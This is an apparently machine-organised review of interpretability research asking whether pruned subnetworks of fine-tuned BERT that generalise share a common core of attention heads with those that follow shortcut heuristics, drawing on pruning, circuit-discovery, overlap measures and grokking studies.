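# Shared and disjoint circuits in sparse subnetworks of fine-tuned language models

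## Fine-tuned models, shortcut heuristics and the question of shared parts

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network that learns general patterns from a large body of text and then trains further on a narrower task, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Researchers can prune such a model by switching off some of its internal parts and running only the rest, called a subnetwork. One model can contain many subnetworks that do the task nearly as well as the full model on data like the training data (in-domain data). But the same subnetworks can disagree sharply on out-of-domain data, which here means test examples where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer.

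Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, measured this disagreement within a single model. They pruned the model to 50% sparsity (removing half of its parts) twelve times, changing only the random seed of the pruning procedure. All twelve subnetworks stayed within about 3 percentage points of the full model's in-domain accuracy, but their accuracy on one type of out-of-domain example ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

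All twelve subnetworks came from the same trained weights, so the difference must lie in which parts each one kept. Perhaps the subnetworks that generalise use different parts of the model from those that do not. Or perhaps they all share a common set of parts, and the ones that generalise have additional parts. The answer matters for understanding how a network comes to generalise, and for whether someone could remove a shortcut from a model by cutting out the parts responsible for it.

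### Inside BERT

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google in *BERT*. BERT is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version, BERT-base. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, and each layer reads them and adds its results to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

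Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token to another. For token i it computes a weight for every token j in the input, with the weights summing to one, and then adds to token i's vector a weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors after a linear transformation. A head that puts most of its weight on matching words in two sentences would therefore give later layers a way to detect repetition. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. It expands the vector to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. If x stands for the stream, one layer performs two updates:

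- x becomes x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + … + head₁₂(x)
- x becomes x + MLP(x)

BERT-base has 110 million adjustable numbers (parameters). Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads and one MLP layer, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in total. Most overlap studies count heads and whole MLP layers, which are usually called components.

This additive design makes pruning by component natural. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write a transformer's output as a sum with one term for each component, plus a term for the original input, so a researcher can delete a component by dropping its term or replacing it with a constant. The terms still depend on each other. Heads within a layer run in parallel, but a head in layer 4 reads a stream that already contains the output of layers 1 to 3, so deleting a head in layer 2 changes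 the layer-4 head's input. Much of the argument about shared parts depends on this interaction between components.

BERT's training has two stages. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in a collection of books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, and trained the model to predict the missing ones. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights, adds a small new classifier on top and adjusts every parameter on labelled examples. For a task about two sentences, the model receives both in one sequence with a separator between them, so an attention head can link a word in one sentence directly to a word in the other. The classifier takes as input only the final vector of a special token at the start of the sequence. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes an hour or less on one of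 Google's machine-learning processors, so researchers can repeat it many times and compare the results.

### Two tasks and the tests that defeat their shortcuts

The first task comes from MNLI, a dataset introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". For each premise, annotators wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. The training set has 392,702 pairs.

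In the Quora Question Pairs (QQP) task, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent. In Hugging Face's copy of the dataset, "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" and a wordier version of it are labeled "duplicate".

Both datasets reward a heuristic, a shallow rule that works in-domain and fails elsewhere. For MNLI, the rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those 133 by adding a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

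The rule fails on the premise "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis "The president advised the doctor". It gives "entailment" because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise doesn't establish whether the president gave any advice. The two sentences contain the same words and differ only in word order, which marks subject and object in English. A rule that only checks which words occur gives the same answer for either order. The rule also gives "entailment" for the premise "The president was advised by the doctor" and the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president". Here the answer is correct, even though the rule still ignores who advised whom. A test set with many pairs like this second one cannot show whether a model uses the rule or understands the sentences.

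McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test set to detect whether a model relies on shortcut heuristics. They generated 30,000 examples from 30 templates, half labeled "entailment" and half "non-entailment", a label that merges "contradiction" and "neutral". Besides word overlap, HANS covers two narrower heuristics, which assume that a premise entails any contiguous phrase or any complete clause it contains. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept", although the premise contains the whole clause.

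Every hypothesis in HANS satisfies the overlap rule, so a model that always follows the rule answers "entailment" to everything, scoring 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the non-entailment half. Bhaskar and colleagues concentrate on four types of non-entailment example, chosen because BERT generalises best on them: subject-object swaps like the one above, misleading prepositional phrases, and clauses embedded under "if" or under a verb such as "believed". Guessing between the two labels would score about 50% on these examples, so a score near zero means the model is consistently applying the wrong rule. Because a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 100%, high accuracy on these examples is meaningful only when in-domain accuracy is high too.

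BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen first tested it. Three linguists who took a sample of HANS averaged 97%. BERT's failure does not seem to come from a lack of capacity, because the same architecture did very well once the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data. Training on MNLI alone did little to discourage shortcuts.

PAWS-QQP tests models trained on question pairs (QQP) in the way HANS tests models trained on MNLI. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) swapped words within Quora questions to make pairs such as "Is a contagious yawn also fake?" and "Is a fake yawn also contagious?", and had people judge whether the two questions meant the same thing. A BERT model trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on PAWS-QQP. About 31% of PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would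 score roughly the same. Bhaskar and colleagues drop the paraphrases and keep 8,696 non-equivalent pairs, so such a model would score zero here too.

### Variation between training runs and over training time

Researchers first noticed the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain behaviour as a difference between whole models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All copies had in-domain accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on an average of 93.1% of examples. On the subject-object swaps in HANS, however, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. The copies varied much less on misleading passive sentences, also in HANS, where none scored above 4%.

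McCoy, Min and Linzen thought the likely explanation was that training can end in many local minima, settings of the weights that no small adjustment improves, and that it reaches one or another almost arbitrarily. They did not test this. Juneja and colleagues later found some support for it in 2022 work, which *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises. They grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low error connects one model's weights to another's, and got essentially the same groups as when sorting by accuracy on HANS's word-overlap cases. So the generalising and rule-following models look like distinct solutions. This doesn't show which parts each solution uses, since two models could rely on the same attention heads with different weights inside them.

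A single model also changes as fine-tuning continues. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four. In-domain accuracy levelled off around the third epoch, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth. With the longer training, BERT-base averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. These averages cover both halves of HANS, so a model that always followed the shortcut heuristic would score 50%, not zero.

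Tu and colleagues credited the late improvement to a few counterexamples in the training data. By their count, 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI have a hypothesis made entirely of premise words, and 247 non-paraphrase pairs in QQP contain identical words. The MNLI figure is higher than the 261 above because the two papers count differently. These pairs make up less than 0.2% of either dataset. To test this explanation, they removed non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and most pretrained models did no better than chance once 6.4% of the training data had been removed. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

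That experiment is good evidence that the counterexamples cause the generalisation. The timing is also consistent with this, though that evidence is only correlational: the model's error on high-overlap exceptions took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than its average error. Accuracy improved less on PAWS-QQP, where BERT-base still reached only 36.1%. QQP has fewer counterexamples, and the pattern is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS-QQP climbed slowly towards 90%. Weaker effects on the question-pair task are therefore to be expected in the pruning studies too.

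BERT is a small, old model, but reliance on spurious patterns is still a concern in larger ones. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters for this reliance. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with 7 billion parameters or more might not generalise through the same internal mechanisms as BERT.

### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

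Tu and colleagues show when a model starts to generalise and which data it needs to do so, but not where in the network this happens. There are two possible accounts of this.

In the competing-subnetworks picture, a model contains several largely separate solutions to its task, some shallow and some general, and it generalises when a general one becomes dominant. The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a small network fits its training data early and suddenly generalises much later. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) attributed this sudden generalisation to competition between "two largely distinct subnetworks". Fine-tuned BERT also generalises late, so the same explanation is a natural one to try.

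In the shared-core picture, the model first learns a set of shallow components. It then generalises by learning further components that take the core's output and correct or refine it. Bhaskar and colleagues call the first set the heuristic core. They favour this picture largely because nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork they extracted from their MNLI model.

The two pictures predict different patterns of overlap. If solutions compete, a subnetwork that generalises and one that follows the shortcut should share few components beyond what chance produces. (Two random halves of BERT's 144 heads share 36 heads on average.) If there is a core, the overlap should be large and asymmetric, with the components of a small rule-following subnetwork mostly reappearing inside the larger ones that generalise. The pictures also predict different results if someone deletes the shortcut components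 from the full model. If solutions compete, the general solution should still work, and might even work better without the competing one. If there is a shared core, the general solution should work less well, because the additional components lose the input they depend on.

However, overlap is easier to measure than to interpret. Two solutions could share the components needed to read any sentence, such as heads that track neighbouring words, and still reach their decisions through separate parts. They could therefore compete even if they share many heads. To determine whether they do, one also has to know what the shared heads compute, whether the generalising components depend on them, and whether a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task would use the same heads.

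## How subnetworks are found and how their overlap is measured

BERT-base has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2¹⁵⁶ (about 10⁴⁷) possible subnetworks. Researchers studying shared parts can search only a tiny fraction of these. Their search procedure fixes what counts as a part and what replaces a removed one, and both choices affect how much two subnetworks appear to share.

### Learning a mask over heads and MLP layers

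Bhaskar and colleagues used structured pruning, which removes whole components rather than individual weights. They first froze the weights of the fine-tuned BERT, so pruning could only select among its existing parts. The rest of their method follows CoFi, which Xia, Zhong and Chen introduced in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022) to make models smaller and faster. CoFi keeps training the weights while it prunes. This suits compression, but the retrained parts would no longer show what the original model contained.

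Each component gets a mask z, and its contribution to the residual stream becomes

- z · a(x) + (1 − z) · ā

where a(x) is the component's output on input x and ā is its mean output over the training data. A mask of 1 leaves the component alone, and a mask of 0 replaces its output with the mean.

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it cannot choose directly between 0 and 1. The usual solution is to let the masks take values in between during training, drawn from the "hard concrete" distribution that Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017). Each component has one learnable number, log α. At each training step the procedure draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

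- s = σ((1/β) · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α)
- s̃ = s · (r − l) + l, with l = −0.1 and r = 1.1
- z = min(1, max(0, s̃))

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed "temperature". The second line stretches the result slightly past both ends of that range and the third clips it, so z can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. A higher log α makes an open mask more likely. Because the draws are random, a mask that is usually closed still opens sometimes, so the search can identify its component as useful.

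The published versions of the first line differ. Bhaskar and colleagues print u/(1 − u) without the logarithm. This is almost certainly a misprint, since that ratio is never negative and the noise could then only push masks open. They also describe their formulation as the same as CoFi's, which includes the logarithm, as does the original by Louizos and colleagues. Louizos and colleagues divide both the noise term and log α by β, whereas Xia and colleagues divide only the noise term and then add log α, but this only rescales log α, which training adjusts anyway.

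Louizos and colleagues set the temperature β to 2/3, while Bhaskar and colleagues report that 1/β is 2/3, which makes β equal to 1.5. For an undecided component (log α = 0), the mask is exactly 0 or 1 in about 34% of draws when β is 2/3 and about 5% when β is 1.5. If Bhaskar and colleagues did use 1.5, the final rounding step determined more of their mask values than it would have at 2/3.

Training adjusts the log α values to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and the subnetwork's. For two sets of label probabilities p and q, the divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the labels, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The target is the full model's output rather than the correct answer, so a subnetwork has a lower loss if it repeats the model's mistakes than if it corrects them. Because the examples come from the in-domain task,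 the loss does not favour a subnetwork that tracks word order over one that counts shared words if both match the full model on MNLI.

With this loss alone, the search would have no reason to remove anything. Louizos and colleagues charge a fixed price for each mask that is likely to be open. Xia and colleagues found that, with a fixed price, different learning rates and pruning schedules could produce models of drastically different sizes. They therefore aimed at a chosen sparsity with a Lagrangian term, a penalty whose strength adjusts during training. Bhaskar and colleagues add the same kind of term to the loss:

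- λ₁ · (t − ŝ) + λ₂ · (t − ŝ)²

The target sparsity is t and the current sparsity is ŝ. Gradient descent changes the masks to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent changes λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. If too few components have been removed, the penalty grows until removing more of them lowers the total loss. CoFi uses ŝ − t instead of t − ŝ, which makes no difference because λ₁ can be positive or negative.

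For 50% sparsity, the procedure raises the target from zero over the first 9,000 of 9,300 training steps. Bhaskar and colleagues found that changing a learning rate by a factor of three could make the procedure unstable. When λ₁ and λ₂ adapted too slowly, almost nothing had been pruned by the time the target reached about 15%. The sparsity then jumped past the target, and performance fell substantially. So a head's absence from one subnetwork is weak evidence that the model doesn't need it.

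Finally, a threshold turns every mask into 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 and chose the one that brought sparsity closest to the target. This threshold was 0.5 for the 50% subnetworks and 0.35 for the 70% ones. A run takes about 90 minutes on one GPU. They chose pruning over the circuit searches described below because it is faster and easier to randomise.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its mean, which removes the head's response to the particular input but keeps its constant contribution. Zero ablation removes both, so a head that only supplies a fixed offset can look essential under zero ablation and dispensable under mean ablation. Interchange ablation instead inserts the activation that the component has on a different input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic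 Interpretability*, citing the argument that zeros and means both push a model into states that real inputs don't produce.

### Masks over weights, searches over edges and attribution scores

The finest-grained alternative gives every weight its own mask. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) did this for about 84 million weights in BERT. Each weight is frozen but has a trainable score, and is set to zero if the score falls below a threshold. A single BERT-base head contains nearly 200,000 weights, so two such subnetworks can both use a head without sharing any of its weights. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided weight-level masks partly because they can produce behaviour completely different from the original model's. This possibility also makes it harder to interpret the better-generalising subnetworks that Liu and colleagues found. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*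 (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), which searched for subnetworks that perform linguistic tasks, eases this concern somewhat. On randomly initialised models, its subnetworks scored lower than a small network trained on top of the model, so masking was less able to learn a task from scratch.

Edge-level searches remove connections between components. Every head reads a sum of earlier outputs, and the edge from head A to head B is A's term in the sum that B reads. Cutting that edge removes A's output from B's input but not from any other component's input. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards, cutting one edge at a time and keeping the cut if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. A cut edge carries A's activation on a "corrupted" input, a similar example that doesn't call for the same answer. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in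 *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use the same kind of replacement but learn all the edge masks at once, using the hard concrete recipe. DiscoGP, the method of *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), learns masks over edges, or over edges and weights jointly. It replaces cut edges with zero, as Chen, Jin and colleagues explain in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), so the circuit has to work on its own. DiscoGP's loss has three terms, which reward matching the model, keeping the circuit small, and poor performance by everything outside the circuit. The third term matters for overlap because it discourages the search from leaving a second working solution outside the circuit.

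Attribution methods skip the search and score every part at once. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use one called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) to score heads and MLP layers. The score estimates how much the answer would change if a component's activation took its value from a corrupted input:

- score ≈ (difference between the two activations) · (average gradient of the answer with respect to the activation)

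The average runs over several points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. Li and Subramani keep the top K% of components for each example, then define the task's circuit as the components that appear for at least P% of examples. They use ablation only afterwards, to test the finished circuit, and reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. Scoring components separately can miss pairs that substitute for each other, because each may score low even if the model fails when both are removed.

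Faster methods can be much less accurate. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues compared three edge-level methods on GPT-2 Small, a text-generating transformer with 117 million parameters. The task was to work out which of two people named in a sentence should receive an object. With 200 examples and equal sparsity, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence from the full model of 0.25 and took 46 minutes to find. ACDC's had a divergence of 0.92 and took 5.2 hours, while EAP, which lacks EAP-IG's averaging step, took 21 seconds but had a divergence of 3.47. EAP-IG can also be much less accurate than ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. One likely reason is that the highest-scoring edges may not form a working path. Overlap between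 circuits that perform this badly would be little help in understanding how the model does the task.

A subnetwork can also be sparse in one unit and dense in another. In the DiscoGP experiments, one weight-level mask kept 3.2% of the weights but left 73% of the graph's nodes (its heads and MLP layers) active. On a different task, a circuit with 3.2% of the edges touched 84% of the nodes. Two subnetworks could therefore share almost no weights or edges but nearly all of their components. Measured overlap also depends on the discovery method, even when the unit is fixed. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another attribution method on the same models and tasks, and the two methods' component circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23.

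### Four measures of overlap

The Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of shared parts by the number of parts in either set:

- J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. Li and Subramani apply it to components and neurons, and Chen and colleagues apply it to edges. J is below 1 whenever two sets differ in size, even if one contains the other. If A has 20 heads and B has the same 20 plus 20 more, the intersection is 20 and the union is 40, so J is 0.5.

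The Jaccard index falls below 1 when one subnetwork contains a smaller one, which is a serious drawback for testing the shared-core picture because that picture predicts such nesting. Bhaskar and colleagues count both heads and MLP layers when they state sparsity, but their runs never removed an MLP layer. A 50% sparse subnetwork therefore has about 66 heads and a 70% sparse one about 35. Even if the larger set contained the smaller one, their Jaccard index over heads could not exceed 0.53.

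Containment corrects for this by dividing by the size of the smaller set:

- C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Containment equals 1 whenever one set lies inside the other. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues extracted two circuits from CodeLlama-13B, one for evaluating logical expressions from written instructions and another for doing so from examples in the prompt. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges and shared 653. That is 63% of the smaller circuit (a containment of 0.63) but only 35% of the edges found in either circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.35). Two random sets of those sizes would share less than one edge on average, since the model has nearly 3.9 million. The shared edges alone reached 72.5% accuracy on the instruction version, compared with 82% for the full model.

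That last check is worth making because shared parts don't guarantee shared function. A single missing connection can make a circuit fail. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, describes an EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in a hand-built circuit for the two-names task but had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it reproduced none of the model's behaviour on the task.

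The third measure is the intersection of many runs, meaning the parts that appear in every subnetwork. Bhaskar and colleagues use it to identify their common heads. The measure is strict, and the intersection cannot grow as runs are added. A head with a 95% chance of surviving each run has only a 54% chance of surviving all twelve, so the number of common heads partly depends on how many times the researchers ran the search. Li and Subramani's threshold P is a less strict version that lets a part be missing from some subnetworks.

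Finally, a researcher can count how often each head survives pruning across runs at two sparsities, then compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Bhaskar and colleagues report 0.82 between their 50% and 70% subnetworks for MNLI. The measure is useful because it doesn't penalise differences in subnetwork size, but it describes averages over runs and can hide competition between solutions. If a model held two disjoint solutions and pruning found each of them half the time at both sparsities, the correlation would be 1 even though no head appeared in every run.

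### What chance predicts, and why that is a low bar

All of these measures need a baseline, because random sets also overlap. Two random sets have a Jaccard index of about 0.33 if each contains half of the heads, and about 0.02 if each contains 4% of the edges. The same value can therefore be close to chance at one sparsity and far above it at another. Containment can also be high by chance when the larger set is big. A random 66 of BERT's 144 heads will include, on average, about 46% of any smaller set.

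For the common heads, Bhaskar and colleagues calculate how many would appear in all twelve of their 70% sparse subnetworks by luck. If each head has a 0.3 chance of surviving a run, and the runs are independent, the expected number is

- 144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

They found nine. The 0.3 is slightly too high, because the surviving MLP layers use up part of the allowance and the true rate for heads is nearer 0.24. Using 0.24 lowers the expected number to about 0.000006, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the nine at either rate.

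But this baseline makes the implausible assumption that every head is equally likely to survive. The twelve runs prune the same model with the same loss, so a head that matters for any purpose will survive more often than one that does nothing. A little unevenness is enough to produce a common set. If ten heads each had a 98% chance of surviving and the other 134 each had about a 25% chance, the average would still be 0.3, and about eight heads would appear in all twelve runs. Those ten might carry out the word-overlap heuristic, or they might only do general work that every sentence requires.

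Rejecting the baseline therefore shows little more than that pruning is not random. A more informative test would be whether a generalising subnetwork shares fewer heads with a rule-following subnetwork than with another generalising one of the same size. Li and Subramani instead compare circuits across unrelated tasks. They also ablate random sets of components with the same size and mix of heads and MLP layers as each circuit, because removing any large set of components does some damage.

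### Effective size

A model's effective size on a dataset measures how many parts it needs, regardless of which ones. Bhaskar and colleagues define it as the size of the smallest faithful subnetwork, meaning one whose accuracy on the dataset is within 3 percentage points of the model's.

Finding the minimum would require an exhaustive search, so they prune to every multiple of 5% sparsity, average the accuracy over three seeds, and take the sparsest level that passes. This gives an upper estimate of the minimum, in steps of about eight components. The estimate also depends on D, and they compute it separately for in-domain data, out-of-domain data and an equal mixture. Merrill and colleagues count active neurons in their related measure for grokking, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

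Matching accuracy is a loose standard of faithfulness, since two networks can score the same while making different mistakes. The CodeLlama circuit for written instructions came within 2.75 points of the full model's accuracy, which would meet this standard, but its answer differed from the full model's on 10% of examples.

Early in fine-tuning, the full model scores close to zero on the HANS non-entailment cases. Any subnetwork that always follows the shortcut is then faithful to the full model, so the out-of-domain effective size starts low whatever the mechanism. Effective size becomes informative once accuracy rises. It should fall as the model begins to generalise if a compact general solution replaces a bulkier one, and rise if the model generalises by adding components to a core.

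## The case for separate, competing subnetworks

In the standard example of grokking, a small network learns addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. It trains on only some of the possible pairs of numbers, and soon answers those perfectly but does badly on the rest. Thousands of steps later, with no new data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises to 100%. Training accuracy was already perfect, so it doesn't show what changed.

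### A sparse subnetwork takes over

Merrill and colleagues looked for the change in a network small enough to follow neuron by neuron. In their task, (40,3) sparse parity, each input is 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The three positions are always the same, and the network has to learn which they are from 1,000 random examples. It has a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Its roughly 42,000 parameters are more than enough to memorise the training set. The researchers trained five such networks with different random seeds.

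Effective sparsity here is the number of neurons left after removing those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stay the same. Measured at each stage of training, it fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalise. This fall could be measured using only the training data. Three of the five networks ended with 6 active neurons and the other two with 8.

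These numbers make sense for three-bit parity because three bits have eight possible patterns and one neuron can detect one pattern. For example, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2 equals 1 when the bits are (+1, +1, −1) and is negative for every other pattern, so the neuron outputs zero for those. Eight such detectors compute parity exactly if the four patterns whose product is +1 get positive output weights and the other four get negative ones.

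Six neurons are also enough. Merrill and colleagues keep the four detectors for the +1 patterns, each with an output weight of +10, and replace the other four with two less selective neurons that have a weight of −1. These two respond to all four −1 patterns. They also respond to two of the +1 patterns, but contribute only −3 there, which the detector's +10 outweighs.

The match in size is suggestive, but Merrill and colleagues present it as speculation. Parity depends only on the sum of the three bits, so four neurons are enough to compute it, but none of the five networks learned that solution.

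Their evidence for two "largely distinct" subnetworks comes from two measurements. The first is the size of each neuron's weights (its norm) over time. Until shortly before generalisation, the neurons of the final subnetwork had about the same average norm as the others. Their norms then grew rapidly while the rest slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then died out, whereas those of the final subnetwork had been inactive until then.

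The second measurement is how often a group of neurons, run alone, agrees with the full network on test examples. The final subnetwork began to reproduce the full network's predictions at the transition, and the remaining neurons agreed with the full network less often afterwards. Both patterns also appeared with weaker weight decay and with four-bit parity.

So different neurons control the output before and after grokking. However, the final subnetwork and "the remaining neurons" are disjoint by definition, and Merrill and colleagues do not report an overlap score between the neurons active before and after. They also could not have found a later group building on an earlier one, as the shared-core account describes, because neurons in a single hidden layer run in parallel and do not receive each other's outputs.

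The early solution may not be pure memorisation either. Merrill and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition, and its accuracy on unseen pairs was above chance even before grokking. That accuracy matched the share of test pairs it could solve by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer from training. On division, where swapping doesn't work, accuracy stayed near zero. The early network had apparently learned a shallow rule, similar to BERT's word-overlap heuristic.

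### Why weight decay favours the general solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason for the general solution to win. Their networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters:

- total loss = prediction loss + α · ½ · (parameter norm)²

The prediction loss keeps falling as the network gives correct answers higher scores (logits), even after every answer is right. Higher scores require larger weights, which the weight penalty discourages. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with a small parameter norm. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 to reach a certain score and a general one needs 6. If the penalty is α/2 times the squared norm, the penalties are 50α and 18α, so training can still reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

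For this to produce grokking, the general circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The model generalised immediately when both tables were learned equally fast, and never generalised when the general table was the less efficient one.

By the same argument, a memorising circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new example, while a general rule should stay equally efficient. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues confirmed both efficiency trends in one-layer transformers, using randomly labelled data to produce networks that could only memorise.

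Varma and colleagues then took networks that had generalised on addition modulo 113 and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was small enough, test accuracy collapsed to near zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". The strength of weight decay did not change the threshold. They also trained 200 networks with dataset sizes near this threshold, and at least six settled at partial accuracy, including one at 83%. Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because they predicted it before observing it.

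But this evidence is stronger for competition than for separate subnetworks. Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for any mechanism that turns inputs into answers, and two such mechanisms could differ in efficiency while sharing neurons. They also acknowledge that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, so their explanation is incomplete.

Later experiments suggest that the total norm mainly affects when networks generalise. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm fixed throughout training, and their networks generalised at every norm they tried within a moderate range. The time this took grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. This is compatible with the efficiency argument, since an efficient circuit also produces higher scores at a fixed norm.

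Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, found that how soon a network generalises depends on which connections it keeps. They pruned a network that had generalised, reset the surviving connections to their initial weights and retrained them. This subnetwork generalised much sooner than a full network scaled to the same norm, and sooner than equally sparse networks pruned by other methods.

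In another test, they froze the weights of a network that had only memorised its training data, then used an algorithm to learn which weights to remove. With those weights removed, test accuracy reached 92% on average. The network may already have contained a general solution, but the search itself may have built it, since the same algorithm can find working subnetworks among untrained weights.

### Two predictions for fine-tuned models

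Bhaskar and colleagues used BERT to test two predictions they took from this work, that the subnetworks would be largely disjoint and that effective size would fall when generalisation begins. They found instead that the subnetworks shared heads and that effective size rose.

The second prediction depends on the relative sizes of the two solutions as well as on competition between them. In the parity task, the early solution is large because it has to store many separate examples, and the general rule is tiny. In MNLI, the early solution is a short rule about shared words, while a general one has to handle word order and embedded clauses, among other things. A general solution could therefore replace the heuristic completely and still need more components than the heuristic did. A rise in effective size is evidence against a grokking-style switch from dense to sparse, but it can't rule out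 every form of competition.

Fine-tuning also differs from grokking in a way that affects the first prediction. The parity network has to build both solutions from random weights, whereas in fine-tuned BERT both solutions can use the pretrained components, so some overlap is likely even if the solutions compete.

The training data differ too. A memorising network gets every training example right, so fitting the data does not require it to change. MNLI contains a few hundred pairs that the word-overlap rule gets wrong, and any component that corrects them lowers the ordinary training loss. Adding a correction for these exceptions may be easier than replacing a rule that works on most of the data.

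The units of analysis are also much larger. A neuron in the parity network has 42 parameters, whereas an MLP layer in BERT-base has about 4.7 million. If two solutions used separate neurons within the same MLP layer, that layer would appear shared in a study that keeps or removes whole layers.

Finally, weight decay is far weaker in fine-tuning than in the grokking experiments. Minegishi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which would shrink an unused weight by about 63% in 1,000 steps. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for 61,360 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 and report no weight decay. Even with a decay of 0.01, a common setting for BERT, an unused weight would shrink by about 1% over the whole run. Weight decay eliminates the losing neurons in grokking but would have almost no effect here, so an abandoned solution could easily survive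 alongside its replacement.

### Sound and faulty components in one language model

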